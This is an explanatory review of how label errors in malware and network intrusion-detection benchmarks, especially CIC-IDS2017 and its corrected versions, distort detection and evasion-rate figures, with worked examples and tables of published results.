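# Label errors in malware and intrusion-detection benchmarks, and their effect on reported evasion rates

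## Labels, evasion rates and how a wrong label changes the rate

A malware detector sorts files into malicious and benign. A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) monitors network traffic for attacks and alerts the network's operators. Older versions of both look for signatures, which are patterns copied from threats that analysts already know. Newer ones use machine learning, in which engineers fit a statistical model to a large collection of examples. Each example has a label, the class assigned to it in the dataset, such as malicious, benign or the name of a particular attack or malware family. The model learns from the labels, and researchers later grade its performance against them.

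Some benchmark labels are wrong. A file labeled malicious may be a harmless installer, and a connection labeled an attack may be somebody loading a web page. Such label errors (label noise, when there are many) affect every figure that depends on the labels, including the results of evasion attacks, in which someone alters a malicious sample until a trained detector classifies it as benign. The main result of an evasion study is the evasion rate, the share of attacked malicious samples that the detector classifies as benign. Label errors sometimes inflate this rate, because a harmless file labeled as malware should easily get past a detector, but they can also lower it. The direction depends on how the researcher counts and on what the detector learned in training.

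### How a detector learns and how researchers test it

A detector receives numbers, called features, computed from a file or a network connection. *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (Kozák and Jureček, 2023) describes two detectors that many attack studies use as targets. One is a set of decision trees trained on a public collection called EMBER. It takes 2,381 features per file, including header fields, imported functions and counts of byte values. The other, MalConv, is a neural network that takes a file's raw bytes, up to the first two million. A flow-based NIDS receives a row of statistics for each flow, which is all the packets of one network connection. These statistics include the flow's duration, the number of bytes it carried and the length of its longest packet.

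During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels on one part of the data. Researchers then run the model on a separate test set and calculate two rates. The detection rate (also called recall or true-positive rate) is the share of samples labelled malicious that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign samples that it flags. In practice, researchers calculate this from the samples labelled benign, because the test set has no other record of which samples are benign.

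Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) followed the usual procedure. They trained on Windows malware from March to May 2024 plus 500 newer samples, tested on malware from the month after, and set the threshold so that 0.5%, 1% or 2% of held-out benign files caused a false alarm.

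Wrong labels can already do damage at this step. Suppose the held-out set has 10,000 files and the limit is 1%, which allows 100 alarms. If 60 of the files are undiscovered malware with high scores, they account for 60 of those alarms, and the threshold must rise until only 40 truly benign files exceed it. The detector then catches less malware, and an attacker doesn't have to lower a file's score as much to evade it. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) makes the general point that, outside special cases, a classifier tuned to perform well on contaminated labels is not the best one on the true labels.

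Li and colleagues note that labelling new malware carefully takes either an expert who reverse-engineers the file or a slow run in an isolated environment, and that neither approach scales. Most dataset builders therefore rely on antivirus products. According to *Trust Under Siege* (2025), a file typically enters a dataset as malware once the number of antivirus engines that flag it passes a chosen threshold, while benign files come from well-monitored repositories. The engine counts usually come from VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with many antivirus engines.

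Researchers sometimes check their labels against a second source. For *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Kozák and Jureček took malware from the VirusShare repository and benign files from a clean Windows 10 installation, then discarded every file that VirusTotal put in the opposite class. This check removes mislabeled files that VirusTotal's engines classify correctly, but keeps those that the engines also misclassify.

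For a network benchmark such as CIC-IDS2017, the builders set up a test network, launch the attacks themselves and then label the recorded flows by time and address. They know which attacks they ran, but the script that matches flows to attacks can still label some flows wrongly.

### What an evasion attack changes

For a sample x, f(x) = 1 if the detector flags it and f(x) = 0 if it does not. In the 2025 paper by Kozák and Jureček, an evasion attack starts from malware with f(x) = 1 and looks for an altered version with f = 0. Malware that the detector already missed before any alteration therefore does not count as an evasion.

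Evasion differs from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. An evasion attack can alter either the real object (the problem space) or the features that describe it (the feature space). *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) illustrates the difference with packet length. A problem-space attacker enlarges an actual packet, which changes the feature "maximum packet length". A feature-space attacker edits that number in the table, and there may be no packet that would produce the new value.

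Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs, and may have to train a stand-in model, called a surrogate, and hope that attacks on it also work on the target.

These choices can matter more than anything else about an experiment. Li and colleagues tested two attacks on the same undefended detector, using the same malware. A white-box attack on the features succeeded every time. A black-box attack that rewrote the program files, guided only by the detector's score, succeeded 13% of the time on average. The attacks differ in both access and what they alter, so the gap can't be attributed to either difference alone. Comparing two evasion rates therefore requires checking both first.

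### Two ways to count

Suppose a researcher attacks every file labeled malicious in the test set and counts how many the detector then classifies as benign. To get an evasion rate, researchers commonly divide that count by one of two totals.

Evasion rate over all samples = samples classified as benign after the attack ÷ all samples labelled malicious.

Evasion rate over detected samples = samples flagged before the attack and classified as benign after it ÷ samples flagged before the attack.

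*Android HIV* (2018) and *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) both calculate the evasion rate by dividing by all malware in the test set. *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (2019) counts evasions in the same way. Its white-box attack on 28,874 malware samples reduced the detection rate to 0.099, which the paper reports as 26,015 evasions. That figure includes every sample not flagged after the attack, so it also includes any that the detector had missed before the attack.

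According to *PhantomCall* (2026), the most widely used measure divides successful evasions by the number of malware samples originally detected. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) uses the same definition. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues, 2023) discards files that the detector had already misclassified. For its tests on commercial antivirus products, it keeps only the 530 malware files that every selected product had recognised before modification. Li and colleagues explain that discarding misclassified files separates the effect of the attack from the detector's ordinary failures.

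The separation matters a good deal for weak detectors. If a detector catches 60% of malware, an attack that does nothing whatever has an evasion rate of 40% over all samples and of zero over detected samples. A reader who knows the detection rate before the attack can convert one figure into the other, provided that the attack never causes the detector to flag a file it used to miss:

rate over detected samples = 1 − (1 − rate over all samples) ÷ detection rate before the attack.

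If only detected samples are counted, the evasion rates of two detectors describe different malware, because the detectors flag different files. Li and colleagues compared nine versions of a detector and avoided this problem by attacking only the files that all nine had flagged. Between 54 and 541 files qualified, depending on the month and the threshold. The comparison is fair, but it covers only malware that even the weakest version detected, which is presumably the least ambiguous malware in the set.

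Some definitions of the evasion rate are ambiguous. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) divides by the total number of files submitted to the classifier, which could describe either method. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) generates its gradient-based attacks from all 3,104 malicious test samples and defines success as the fraction of attacks that evade detection. This definition doesn't specify whether a file missed before the attack counts as a success, which affects the rate.

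### Where a label can go wrong

A wrong label in the test set distorts the measurement but does not affect the detector, which gives each file the same score whatever its label. The error arises when the researcher counts the mislabeled files under the wrong class.

A wrong label in the training set changes the detector itself. The detector may then flag a type of harmless program or miss a type of malware, and it will keep doing so even if the test labels are perfect.

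An attack can also make a correct label wrong, because altering a program can break it. The altered file keeps the original's "malicious" label, but if it no longer runs, or runs without doing harm, it is no longer malware, and a detector that lets it through has made no mistake. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* therefore also reports the semantics preservation rate, the share of successful evasions that keep the original program's behaviour. Multiplying it by the evasion rate gives the share of files that both evade detection and still work. If the researcher counts a broken file as a failed attack, this correction can only lower the evasion rate, whereas the effect of errors in the original labels is less predictable.

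### A worked example

In a made-up example, a test set has 1,000 files labelled malicious, of which 100 are actually benign. The detector flags 855 of the 900 real malware files, a detection rate of 95%. An attack then modifies those 855 files, and 171 of them evade detection. The true evasion rate over detected files is 171 ÷ 855, or 20%. Over all 900 real malware files it is 24%, because that rate also counts the 45 files the detector missed before the attack.

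We now score the same attack with the dataset's labels. We assume the detector treats the 100 mislabelled files much as it treats other harmless files and flags only 5 of them. Those 5 probably score close to the threshold, so we also assume the attack flips them all. After the attack, the detector passes 316 of the 1,000 files: the 171 evasions, the 45 old misses, the 95 harmless files it rightly never flagged, and the 5 that flipped. The rate over all files is therefore 31.6%. The rate over detected files is 176 ÷ 860, or 20.5%, close to the correct 20%.

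Discarding the files that the detector had already missed also removes 95 of the 100 label errors, without anyone having to identify them. This works because a harmless file labelled malicious is counted as missed malware when the detector correctly classifies it as harmless.

Filtering out undetected files stops working if the detector has learned the label errors. Suppose the training set contained similar harmless files with the same wrong label, and the detector now flags 90 of the 100 mislabelled files. These 90 pass the filter and count as detected malware. If all of them evade detection under attack, the evasion rate over detected files is 261 ÷ 945, or 27.6%. If none of them do, it is 171 ÷ 945, or 18.1%.

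| Case | Mislabelled files flagged | Of those, flipped | Measured detection rate | Evasion rate over all files | Evasion rate over detected files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels (900 real malware files) | none in the set | none in the set | 95.0% | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| Noise not learned | 5 | 5 | 86.0% | 31.6% | 20.5% |
| Noise learned, all flip | 90 | 90 | 94.5% | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Noise learned, none flips | 90 | 0 | 94.5% | 22.6% | 18.1% |

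The 90 files could either evade the detector or still be flagged. A harmless file that only faintly resembles malware may need little alteration before its score drops below the threshold. But many attacks only add material to a file. If the detector has learned to treat a packaging tool as a sign of malware, these attacks leave the tool's traces in place, and the detector continues to flag the file.

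The rate over detected files is a weighted average of the flip rate among real malware, s, and the flip rate among mislabelled files, t. If w is the share of mislabelled files among all detected files, then:

measured rate − true rate = w × (t − s).

Label errors raise the reported evasion rate when mislabelled files flip more easily than real malware, and lower it when they flip less easily. The size of the effect depends on w, which is 0.6% (5 of 860) when the detector has not learned the wrong labels and 9.5% (90 of 945) when it has.

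The formula also implies that mislabelled files can raise a low evasion rate more than a high one. With a true rate of 20%, they can raise the measured rate much more than they can lower it, but with a true rate of 90%, the same 90 learned files could raise it to 91.0% at most and could lower it to 81.4%. Mislabelled files in the test set therefore can't account for much of a near-total evasion rate over detected samples, unless they make up a large part of what the detector flags. If such a rate is misleading, the more likely causes are broken files, unrealistic access or a detector that bad training labels made fragile.

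The rate over all files, by contrast, depends only on how many files the detector still flags after the attack, so it is 31.6% in both cases where every flagged mislabelled file flips. Label errors inflate this rate whenever the detector, after the attack, flags a smaller share of the mislabelled files than of the real malware. This is usually the case because a working detector leaves most harmless files unflagged. The suspicion that label noise inflates evasion rates is therefore best supported for this rate.

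In the table, a detector unaffected by the wrong labels has a measured detection rate of 86%, and one that has learned them has a rate of 94.5%. The two are equally good at detecting real malware, but the second also flags 90 of the 100 harmless files mislabelled as malware. A high score on noisy labels may therefore mean that the training and test data share the same mistakes.

The simpler of these situations has an exact correction. In *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) study test sets whose positive class contains some negatives. The measured detection rate is the correctly labelled share times the true detection rate, plus the mislabelled share times the false-positive rate. Here that gives 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86%, and anyone who knows the mislabelled share can solve this equation for the true detection rate of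 95%.

The correction assumes that the detector flags the mislabelled files as often as other harmless files. This assumption is badly wrong if the detector has learned the label errors. For example, the measured detection rate of 94.5%, combined with a false-positive rate of 5% on ordinary benign files, gives a "true" detection rate of about 104%. That result is impossible, so the problem is easy to spot, but a smaller error that left the rate below 100% would go unnoticed.

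Other fields that evaluate classifiers against imperfect references have the same problem. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, ran simulations with error levels realistic for satellite imaging and found that the size and direction of the bias in accuracy metrics depended on how common the positive class was and what kind of errors the reference contained.

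### What wrong training labels do to a detector

For simplicity, the example held the true evasion rate at 20% throughout, but training on wrong labels can also make real malware easier or harder to disguise.

The best evidence that training on wrong labels makes attacks easier comes from image recognition. Large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly, wrong labels included, and still do well on new images. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues showed that such networks can still be vulnerable to attack. They randomly flipped labels in a standard set of handwritten digits, trained networks to zero training error, and found that vulnerability rose with the share of flipped labels. A network that memorises a wrong label also assigns the wrong class to a small region around that training example, and an attacker can succeed by pushing a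 nearby input into that region.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022) formalize this picture as a theorem in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*. Suppose an attacker can move an input by up to a distance ρ, and define adversarial risk as the chance that a randomly drawn input has a misclassified point within that distance. Let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover the region where the data lie, and let η be the probability that each training label is wrong. If the training set has at least (8N/η) × log(2N/δ) examples, then with probability 1 − δ any classifier that fits every training label has an adversarial risk of at least one quarter. This is because, with that many examples, a large part of the data has a wrongly labelled example close by.

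The theorem holds for any such classifier, but N grows extremely fast with the number of features. For the handwritten digits, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would need around 10^784 training images to account for an effect already visible with 50,000. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism exists, but something about how real networks learn must make it much stronger than the theorem guarantees. Paleka and Sanyal also found that human labellers' mistakes harm robustness less than the same number of random label flips.

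It is unclear how far this applies to malware, and surveys of the wider literature don't fully agree even about images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) states flatly that memorising mislabelled data hurts robustness. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) questions whether memorisation as such causes adversarial vulnerability, but allows that memorising examples which resemble the wrong class may blur the boundary between classes. Mislabelled examples would often be of this kind, so the two surveys probably disagree less than they appear to.

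Paleka and Sanyal's reassuring result about human labeling mistakes in images may not transfer to malware. Errors that come from antivirus votes are unlikely to be random and probably cluster in particular kinds of software. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark of Android malware, warns that noise which depends on a sample's features can substantially reduce the accuracy of malware family classification even at low levels, and that it does more harm than uniform noise. This warning is about accuracy, not resistance to attack, so it does not contradict Paleka and Sanyal, but it is a reason not to rely on the image result.

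For a detector with two classes, the direction of the training error should also matter. Malware labelled benign creates regions among the malware that the detector treats as benign, which makes evasion easier. Benign files labelled malicious make the detector flag more of the files that resemble them, which raises false alarms but may also make real malware harder to disguise. Standard scores can miss either effect. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that a common summary measure of detection performance barely changed under most conditions when mislabelled adversarial files entered the training data.

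An experiment has to be designed to separate the effects of label errors in training data from those in test data. *AndroTruth* (2025), a set of Android malware with labels drawn from experts' technical reports, offers one design, in which the same classifier is trained on several noisy sources of labels and always tested against the expert labels. Because the test labels stay fixed, they cannot cause differences in the score. To isolate the effect of test errors instead, researchers can keep one trained detector and rescore it with corrected test labels.

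If a researcher corrects a whole dataset, retrains and attacks again, this changes the detector, the grading and the set of detected files all at once. To work out how much each change contributed to a difference in the evasion rate, the researcher would need to measure the rate with all four combinations of original and corrected labels in training and testing, running the attack anew on each of the two detectors.

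## CIC-IDS2017: how the labels went wrong

CIC-IDS2017 is one of the most widely used public datasets for testing network intrusion detectors. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded it in a test network over five days in July 2017, aiming to replace older benchmarks. The institute's web page for the data, *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, describes most of the eleven datasets released since 1998 as out of date and unreliable.

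The institute collected traffic from 25 real users and built software profiles that imitate it to generate the benign traffic, according to fkie-cad's short description of the dataset, *cic ids2017*. It launched attacks on every day except the first. They included password guessing against file-transfer and remote-login servers, denial-of-service (DoS) attacks that try to overload a web server, port scans that check which services a machine runs, attacks on web pages, and a botnet, in which an attacker remotely controls infected machines. The dataset has about 2.8 million flows in 15 classes, one benign and 14 malicious.

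In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen checked how the institute had made CIC-IDS2017. They read the source code of the tool that builds the flows, inspected the traffic by hand and found faults at almost every stage. Their corrected version rebuilds or relabels more than 20% of the original traffic records.

### Labels from addresses and times

The institute labelled each flow using only its IP addresses and time, without checking its contents. A flow from an attacker's address to a victim's address during an attack's time window received that attack's label, and every other flow was labelled benign.

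This is a sensible way to label millions of flows, and it is probably enough for a port scan. But it only works if the flow records are correct and everything an attacking machine sends during an attack is part of the attack. Neither condition holds in CIC-IDS2017. The published time windows are also slightly off, and Engelen and colleagues had to adjust them before they could reproduce the institute's labels.

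### Connections cut in two

The institute built its flows with its own program, CICFlowMeter, which groups packets that have the same two addresses, two port numbers and protocol. It closes a flow after 120 seconds or when the connection ends, but it detects the end of a connection incorrectly.

Most of the traffic uses TCP, the protocol behind web pages, email and file transfer. When one side of a TCP connection has nothing more to send, it sends a packet with a FIN flag. The other side may still be sending, so the connection ends only when both sides have sent a FIN. CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN. The remaining packets, usually just an acknowledgement and the second FIN, became a separate flow, which Engelen and colleagues call a "TCP appendix".

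An appendix has the same addresses as the connection it came from and falls in the same time window, so it gets the same label. The last two packets of a password-guessing attack therefore appear in the dataset as a separate attack. Appendices make up 25.9% of all flows and around half of those in several attack classes.

Most appendices are the tail ends of benign connections, and labelling those benign does little harm, so the 25.9% is not a label error rate. The harm is in the attack classes, where the repair reduced the number of labelled flows from 556,586 to 442,952, or by about 20%. That is a net figure, because the repair also added some flows. CICFlowMeter had ignored RST packets, which abort a connection, and fixing this split some records that it had previously merged.

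Appendices could also cause attack flows to be labelled benign. When a flow timed out, CICFlowMeter gave the next flow between the same two machines the same source and destination. If the timed-out flow was an appendix, the next one could be reversed, with the victim recorded as the source. The labelling rule checks for an attacker at the source, so it could miss a reversed attack flow.

Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, question whether cutting a flow at the first FIN is an error. Commercial flow-recording tools commonly do this, so a detector in a real network would see similar fragments. They also found a new fault in the repaired program. It marks a finished flow for removal but keeps adding packets to it, so some records contain more than 100 FIN or RST flags. Both objections seem fair, but neither justifies labelling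 an appendix, the fragment left over after the cut, as an attack. A real network may well produce flows of two closing packets, and a benchmark can include them as long as it doesn't grade a detector on recognising them as password guessing.

### Attacks that did not happen

All the attacks in the dataset except port scans need an open connection and data sent through it, called the payload. Engelen and colleagues found many attack flows in which the attacker sent no payload.

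The reasons differ by class. Most flows labelled as web password guessing or cross-site scripting (XSS, in which the attacker plants code in a web page) are empty because the tools made many attempts through a handful of connections. In the botnet class, the master rejected two out of three connection attempts by the infected machines. Two slow DoS attacks, Slowhttptest and Slowloris, apparently brought the web server down, so the attacker's further attempts to connect failed. The rule labelled all these flows as attacks because they had the right addresses and times.

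Engelen and colleagues relabelled such flows by adding "Attempted" to the name of the original attack. Their table lists 447,362 Attempted flows, which can't be right, because the relabelling didn't change benign flows or port scans, and the other attack classes lost only 9,103 flows in total. The printed number is presumably a slip, since it is exactly the amount by which the benign class shrank in the earlier repair of the flows. Using it would distort any error rate calculated from the table, because 9,103 flows are 2% of the attack flows in the repaired data, while 447,362 would be more than all of them.

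The DoS Hulk tool is supposed to hold each connection to a web server open for about two minutes, but the version the institute used sends a request to close the connection, and the server closes it. Engelen and colleagues conclude that the attack was ineffective and that the class can't serve its intended purpose. Nearly all Hulk flows still kept their attack label in the corrected version because they carry a payload. These 158,469 flows make up more than a third of all attack flows in that version.

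### Detection before and after the corrections

To see how the errors affected a detector, Engelen and colleagues trained a Random Forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the class, on three versions of the data: the original, one with rebuilt flows, and one with both rebuilt flows and relabelled empty attack flows. They tested on a quarter of each version and counted Attempted flows as benign. The table gives the number of flows in each class and the recall, the share of a class's test flows that the model assigned to that class. The Attempted count is the corrected one.

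| Class | Flows, original | Flows, rebuilt | Flows, relabelled | Recall, original | Recall, rebuilt | Recall, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2,271,326 | 1,823,964 | 1,823,964 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Attempted | 0 | 0 | 9,103 | – | – | – |
| FTP-Patator | 7,934 | 3,984 | 3,973 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SSH-Patator | 5,898 | 2,988 | 2,980 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DoS GoldenEye | 10,293 | 7,647 | 7,567 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
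| DoS Hulk | 230,124 | 159,048 | 158,469 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DoS Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 5,109 | 1,742 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DoS Slowloris | 5,791 | 5,707 | 4,001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Heartbleed | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Web XSS | 652 | 679 | 27 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Web SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 12 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
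| Infiltration | 36 | 48 | 32 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| DDoS | 128,022 | 95,123 | 95,123 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 in all three versions because the classes that changed most are so small that they hardly affect it. A researcher who reported only overall accuracy would have missed the changes. Several of the rows are also based on very few test flows. For example, there were only three for SQL injection, and the model missed all of them.

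Botnet recall rose from 0.45 to 0.99. The original model had learned to associate botnet traffic with RST packets, so it was recognising failed connections. In the final version, it relied partly on the absence of RST packets. Engelen and colleagues treat the higher score as a sign of better data, and it probably is, but the new cue may be a by-product of the relabelling. Once the rejected botnet connections count as benign, an RST packet becomes evidence that a flow is not botnet traffic. A recall of 0.99 therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to recognise botnet behaviour.

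A detector can also improve without any change in its score, as happened with the Slowhttptest attack. Recall stayed at 0.99 although the class lost two-thirds of its flows, but the model trained on the final version, unlike earlier ones, used the time between packets. A human analyst would look at the same feature, because the attack sends fragments of a request at intervals.

Repairing the flows made the results slightly worse for a few classes. Engelen and colleagues explain that appendices were easier for the original model to classify than real attack flows. The model could tell them apart by features such as header length and TCP's initial window size, which depend on the attack tool rather than the attack. This doesn't obviously explain the worse results for port scans, where the number of flows barely changed.

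### Label errors apart from flow errors

Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, went further than the 2021 study. They reviewed both CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and reported many undocumented errors in how the institute had run the attacks, computed the features and assigned the labels. They then rebuilt the data and published the labelling code, which had never been public. The rebuilt data differ from the original in both flows and labels, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The released code includes separate labelling scripts for an experiment on that effect alone. Such an experiment changes only the labels, so a faulty flow-builder can't be the cause of any difference in the score.

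The 2021 results allow a rough version of the same comparison, because the last step relabelled the rebuilt data without changing any flows. Relabelling raised botnet recall from 0.40 to 0.99 and XSS recall from 0.16 to 0.67. It also raised precision for web password guessing, the share of flows assigned to that class that really belong to it, from 0.69 to 1.00. Rebuilding the flows had slightly lowered botnet recall and barely changed the password-guessing precision. Nearly all of the improvement for these classes therefore came from the labels.

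Even so, the comparison doesn't show whether the detector improved or only its grading did, because Engelen and colleagues retrained the model for every version. Some of the gain in botnet recall must come from grading alone, since two-thirds of the class no longer counted as attacks. These were rejected connections, which look like any other failed connection. Separating the effect of grading from real improvement would require the four combinations of old and new labels described earlier.

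### Attacks that nobody labelled

Researchers can find empty connections labelled as attacks by looking through the attack classes. Attacks labelled benign are harder to find because they are among nearly two million harmless flows. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances* (Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks that the institute carried out but labelled benign, as well as packets that the capture duplicated or recorded in the wrong order.

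Pekar and Jozsa counted these faults. Between 3.6% and 6.1% of each day's packets were duplicates. Far fewer were out of order, about 30,000 in the whole week, with the largest number on Wednesday, the day of the DoS attacks. The labelling error was much bigger. The version by Lanvin and colleagues labels 64,185 of Thursday's flows as port scans, while the original and the 2021 correction label none. In the 2021 correction, these missing labels outnumbered the relabelled empty flows by seven to one.

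The Thursday port scans labelled benign also gave any detector trained on the whole week contradictory examples, because around 159,000 port-scan flows from Friday are labelled as attacks. In testing, if a detector correctly flagged a Thursday scan, that would have counted as a false alarm.

Lanvin and colleagues report, as their title indicates, that the corrections make a significant difference to detection. Pekar and Jozsa tried to confirm this with a Random Forest that only had to separate attacks from benign traffic, and they didn't find the large gains that the two correction papers describe. They conclude that a Random Forest performs well whatever the quality of the data, and warn that its good scores can hide faults in a dataset. On the original data its accuracy was above 99% on every day. But on Tuesday 97% of the flows are benign, so a detector that never raised an alarm would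 have an accuracy of 97%. The detection rates look less stable:

| Day | Original | Corrected by Engelen and colleagues | Corrected by Lanvin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 77.2% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Wednesday | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Thursday | 89.0% | 88.1% | 99.9% |
| Friday | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Port scans account for most of Thursday's increase. In the 2021 version, the day has 222 attack flows, nearly all of them web attacks or infiltration. In the version by Lanvin and colleagues, it has 64,407, of which more than 99% are port scans. A detection rate of 99.9% over that total is therefore almost no evidence of how well a detector finds web attacks.

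Tuesday's results are more puzzling. On the original data the model missed almost a quarter of the flows labelled as password guessing, whereas Engelen and colleagues had found a recall of 98% to 99% for the same classes. The choice of features may explain the difference. Pekar and Jozsa kept only features that two flow-recording programs have in common. This removed header length, segment size and initial window size, three of the four features that had let the earlier model recognise appendices. Removing the appendices eliminates about half of Tuesday's attack flows. If the model caught all the real attacks, a recall of 77% would mean that it also flagged just over half of the rest.

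Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the worked example in the previous section, where a detector that had learned the label errors scored higher than one that had not. A dataset that Pekar and Jozsa built also gives it some support. They ended flows at the first FIN, as in the original, and also at the first RST, which the original ignored. But they labelled flows without a payload as benign unless the flows belonged to a port scan. The Tuesday detection rate on this dataset was 99.97%, which suggests that cutting connections short does not hurt detection much if the fragments get sensible labels.

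### Errors in the corrections

In August 2023 Lanvin found that the published labelling scripts for the two corrected datasets also contained a mistake. Lanvin's GitHub post, *Fixes for labelling scripts* (mlanvin, 2023), explains that the scripts deleted every row with a missing value before assigning labels. Some features, such as the average time between packets, have no value in a flow with a single packet, and port scans produce many such flows. As a result, the scripts left almost half of the port-scan flows unlabelled.

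Deleting rows with missing values is a routine step in preparing data, but in this dataset it can disproportionately remove one kind of attack. In the version by Lanvin and colleagues, Pekar and Jozsa counted 33,287 such rows on Thursday and no more than about 3,000 on any other day.

In the same discussion, Lanvin and Engelen returned to the reversed flows. CICFlowMeter takes the sender of the first packet as the source, so it reversed connections where the capture had recorded the server's reply before the request. Lanvin proposed applying the labelling rule in both directions. Engelen objected that the flows would then have the right label but swapped features, with the attacker's bytes in the victim's columns, and changed CICFlowMeter to turn such flows around. Lanvin replied that some port scans really do begin with a reply packet, so the change would reverse flows that had been correct.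 The thread ends there, with the two still disagreeing about what a correct record would look like.

CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has similar problems. The institute recorded it a year later on a larger network of hundreds of rented cloud machines, and used CICFlowMeter again. Engelen and colleagues found faults in its flows too. Liu and colleagues instruct users to delete a capture file that repeats the previous day's traffic. *NetSentry* (2022), which presents a detector for the early stages of network attacks, reports that two attack classes, password guessing against file-transfer servers and Slowhttptest, contain only SYN and RST packets (connection requests and refusals). The NetSentry team removed the mislabelled traffic and recorded new password-guessing traffic to replace it.

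### Is a failed attack an attack?

The number of wrong labels in CIC-IDS2017 depends on whether one counts Attempted flows as malicious. In the rebuilt data, they make up 96% of the flows labelled XSS, 89% of web password guessing, 67% of botnet traffic, 66% of Slowhttptest and 30% of Slowloris. If they are counted as malicious, these percentages don't reflect labelling errors.

The reason for calling these flows benign is that a flow-based detector classifies each flow separately, and a rejected connection from an infected machine may be identical to one from a laptop with an outdated bookmark. Engelen and colleagues argue that such a detector can't be expected to recognize that the first belongs to a larger attack. Their new label was meant to separate the attacker's intent from the effect.

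On the other hand, a network operator would want to know that a machine was trying to reach a botnet's controller, whether or not it got through. The Slowhttptest flows are empty because the attack had already taken the server down, so a rule based strictly on effects would label them benign.

The rule about effects is also hard to apply consistently. If a connection that achieves nothing is not an attack, DoS Hulk should lose its label as well. The dataset's "label error rate" therefore depends on the labelling convention, and a reader needs to know which one produced a reported figure. Of the original 556,586 attack flows, the share with wrong labels is close to zero if labels depend on who sent the flow, roughly 22% if appendices and empty flows count as errors, and about 50% if Hulk flows do too. These shares are approximate because they come from net changes in the class totals, and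 they leave out the port scans labelled benign.

Leaving out the Attempted flows is a third option and seems the best one for measuring evasion. If an attacker alters an empty connection and the detector then passes it, no attack has got through, so the flow doesn't belong in the count of attacks. Labelling these flows benign causes a smaller problem. By the counts above, they would make up about 0.5% of the benign class, so a detector that flagged them all would use up half of a 1% false-alarm limit, even though many operators would welcome those alerts. Pekar and Jozsa excluded these flows from the 2021 version, although they labelled most flows without a payload benign in the two datasets they made.

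### The versions that researchers use

Studies that report using CIC-IDS2017 may have used any of several datasets. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists the improved versions of CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, as well as LYCOS-IDS2017, another rebuild made with a rewritten flow-building program. The data varied between studies even before the corrections had spread. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the class counts in studies that used the original release and found no two alike, because researchers had merged classes, dropped some and sampled from others.

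Recent papers still differ on whether they use corrected labels. *Payload-Aware Intrusion Detection with CMAE and Large Language Models* (2025) used a pre-processed subset of about one million packets with missing values already removed, which does not correct any labels. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used Liu and colleagues' improved releases of both datasets and followed their recommendation to count Attempted flows as benign.

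Zaro also removed 384,746 flows from CIC-IDS2017 that were exact copies of another flow with the same label, and 28 that had identical features but different labels. Only 7,695 distinct port-scan flows remained, compared with well over 150,000 in the earlier corrected versions. A researcher who splits the data at random without removing these duplicates will test a detector largely on port scans that also appear in its training data.

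After the cleaning, four detectors still caught 99.9% to 100% of attacks of known types, with about 1% false alarms. Zaro calls these figures a ceiling, not an estimate of performance in the field, because flows from the same attack session are nearly identical and a random split puts them in both the training and test sets. When Zaro trained three of the detectors on the earlier part of each class's traffic and tested them on the later part, the weakest still caught 96.2%, so the benchmark remains easy even with correct labels. Correcting the labels also left some classes very small. All the web attacks together come to 104 distinct flows, of which 32 were available for each test, so a single missed flow changes the detection rate by three percentage points.

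## The same evasion attack on original and corrected CIC-IDS2017

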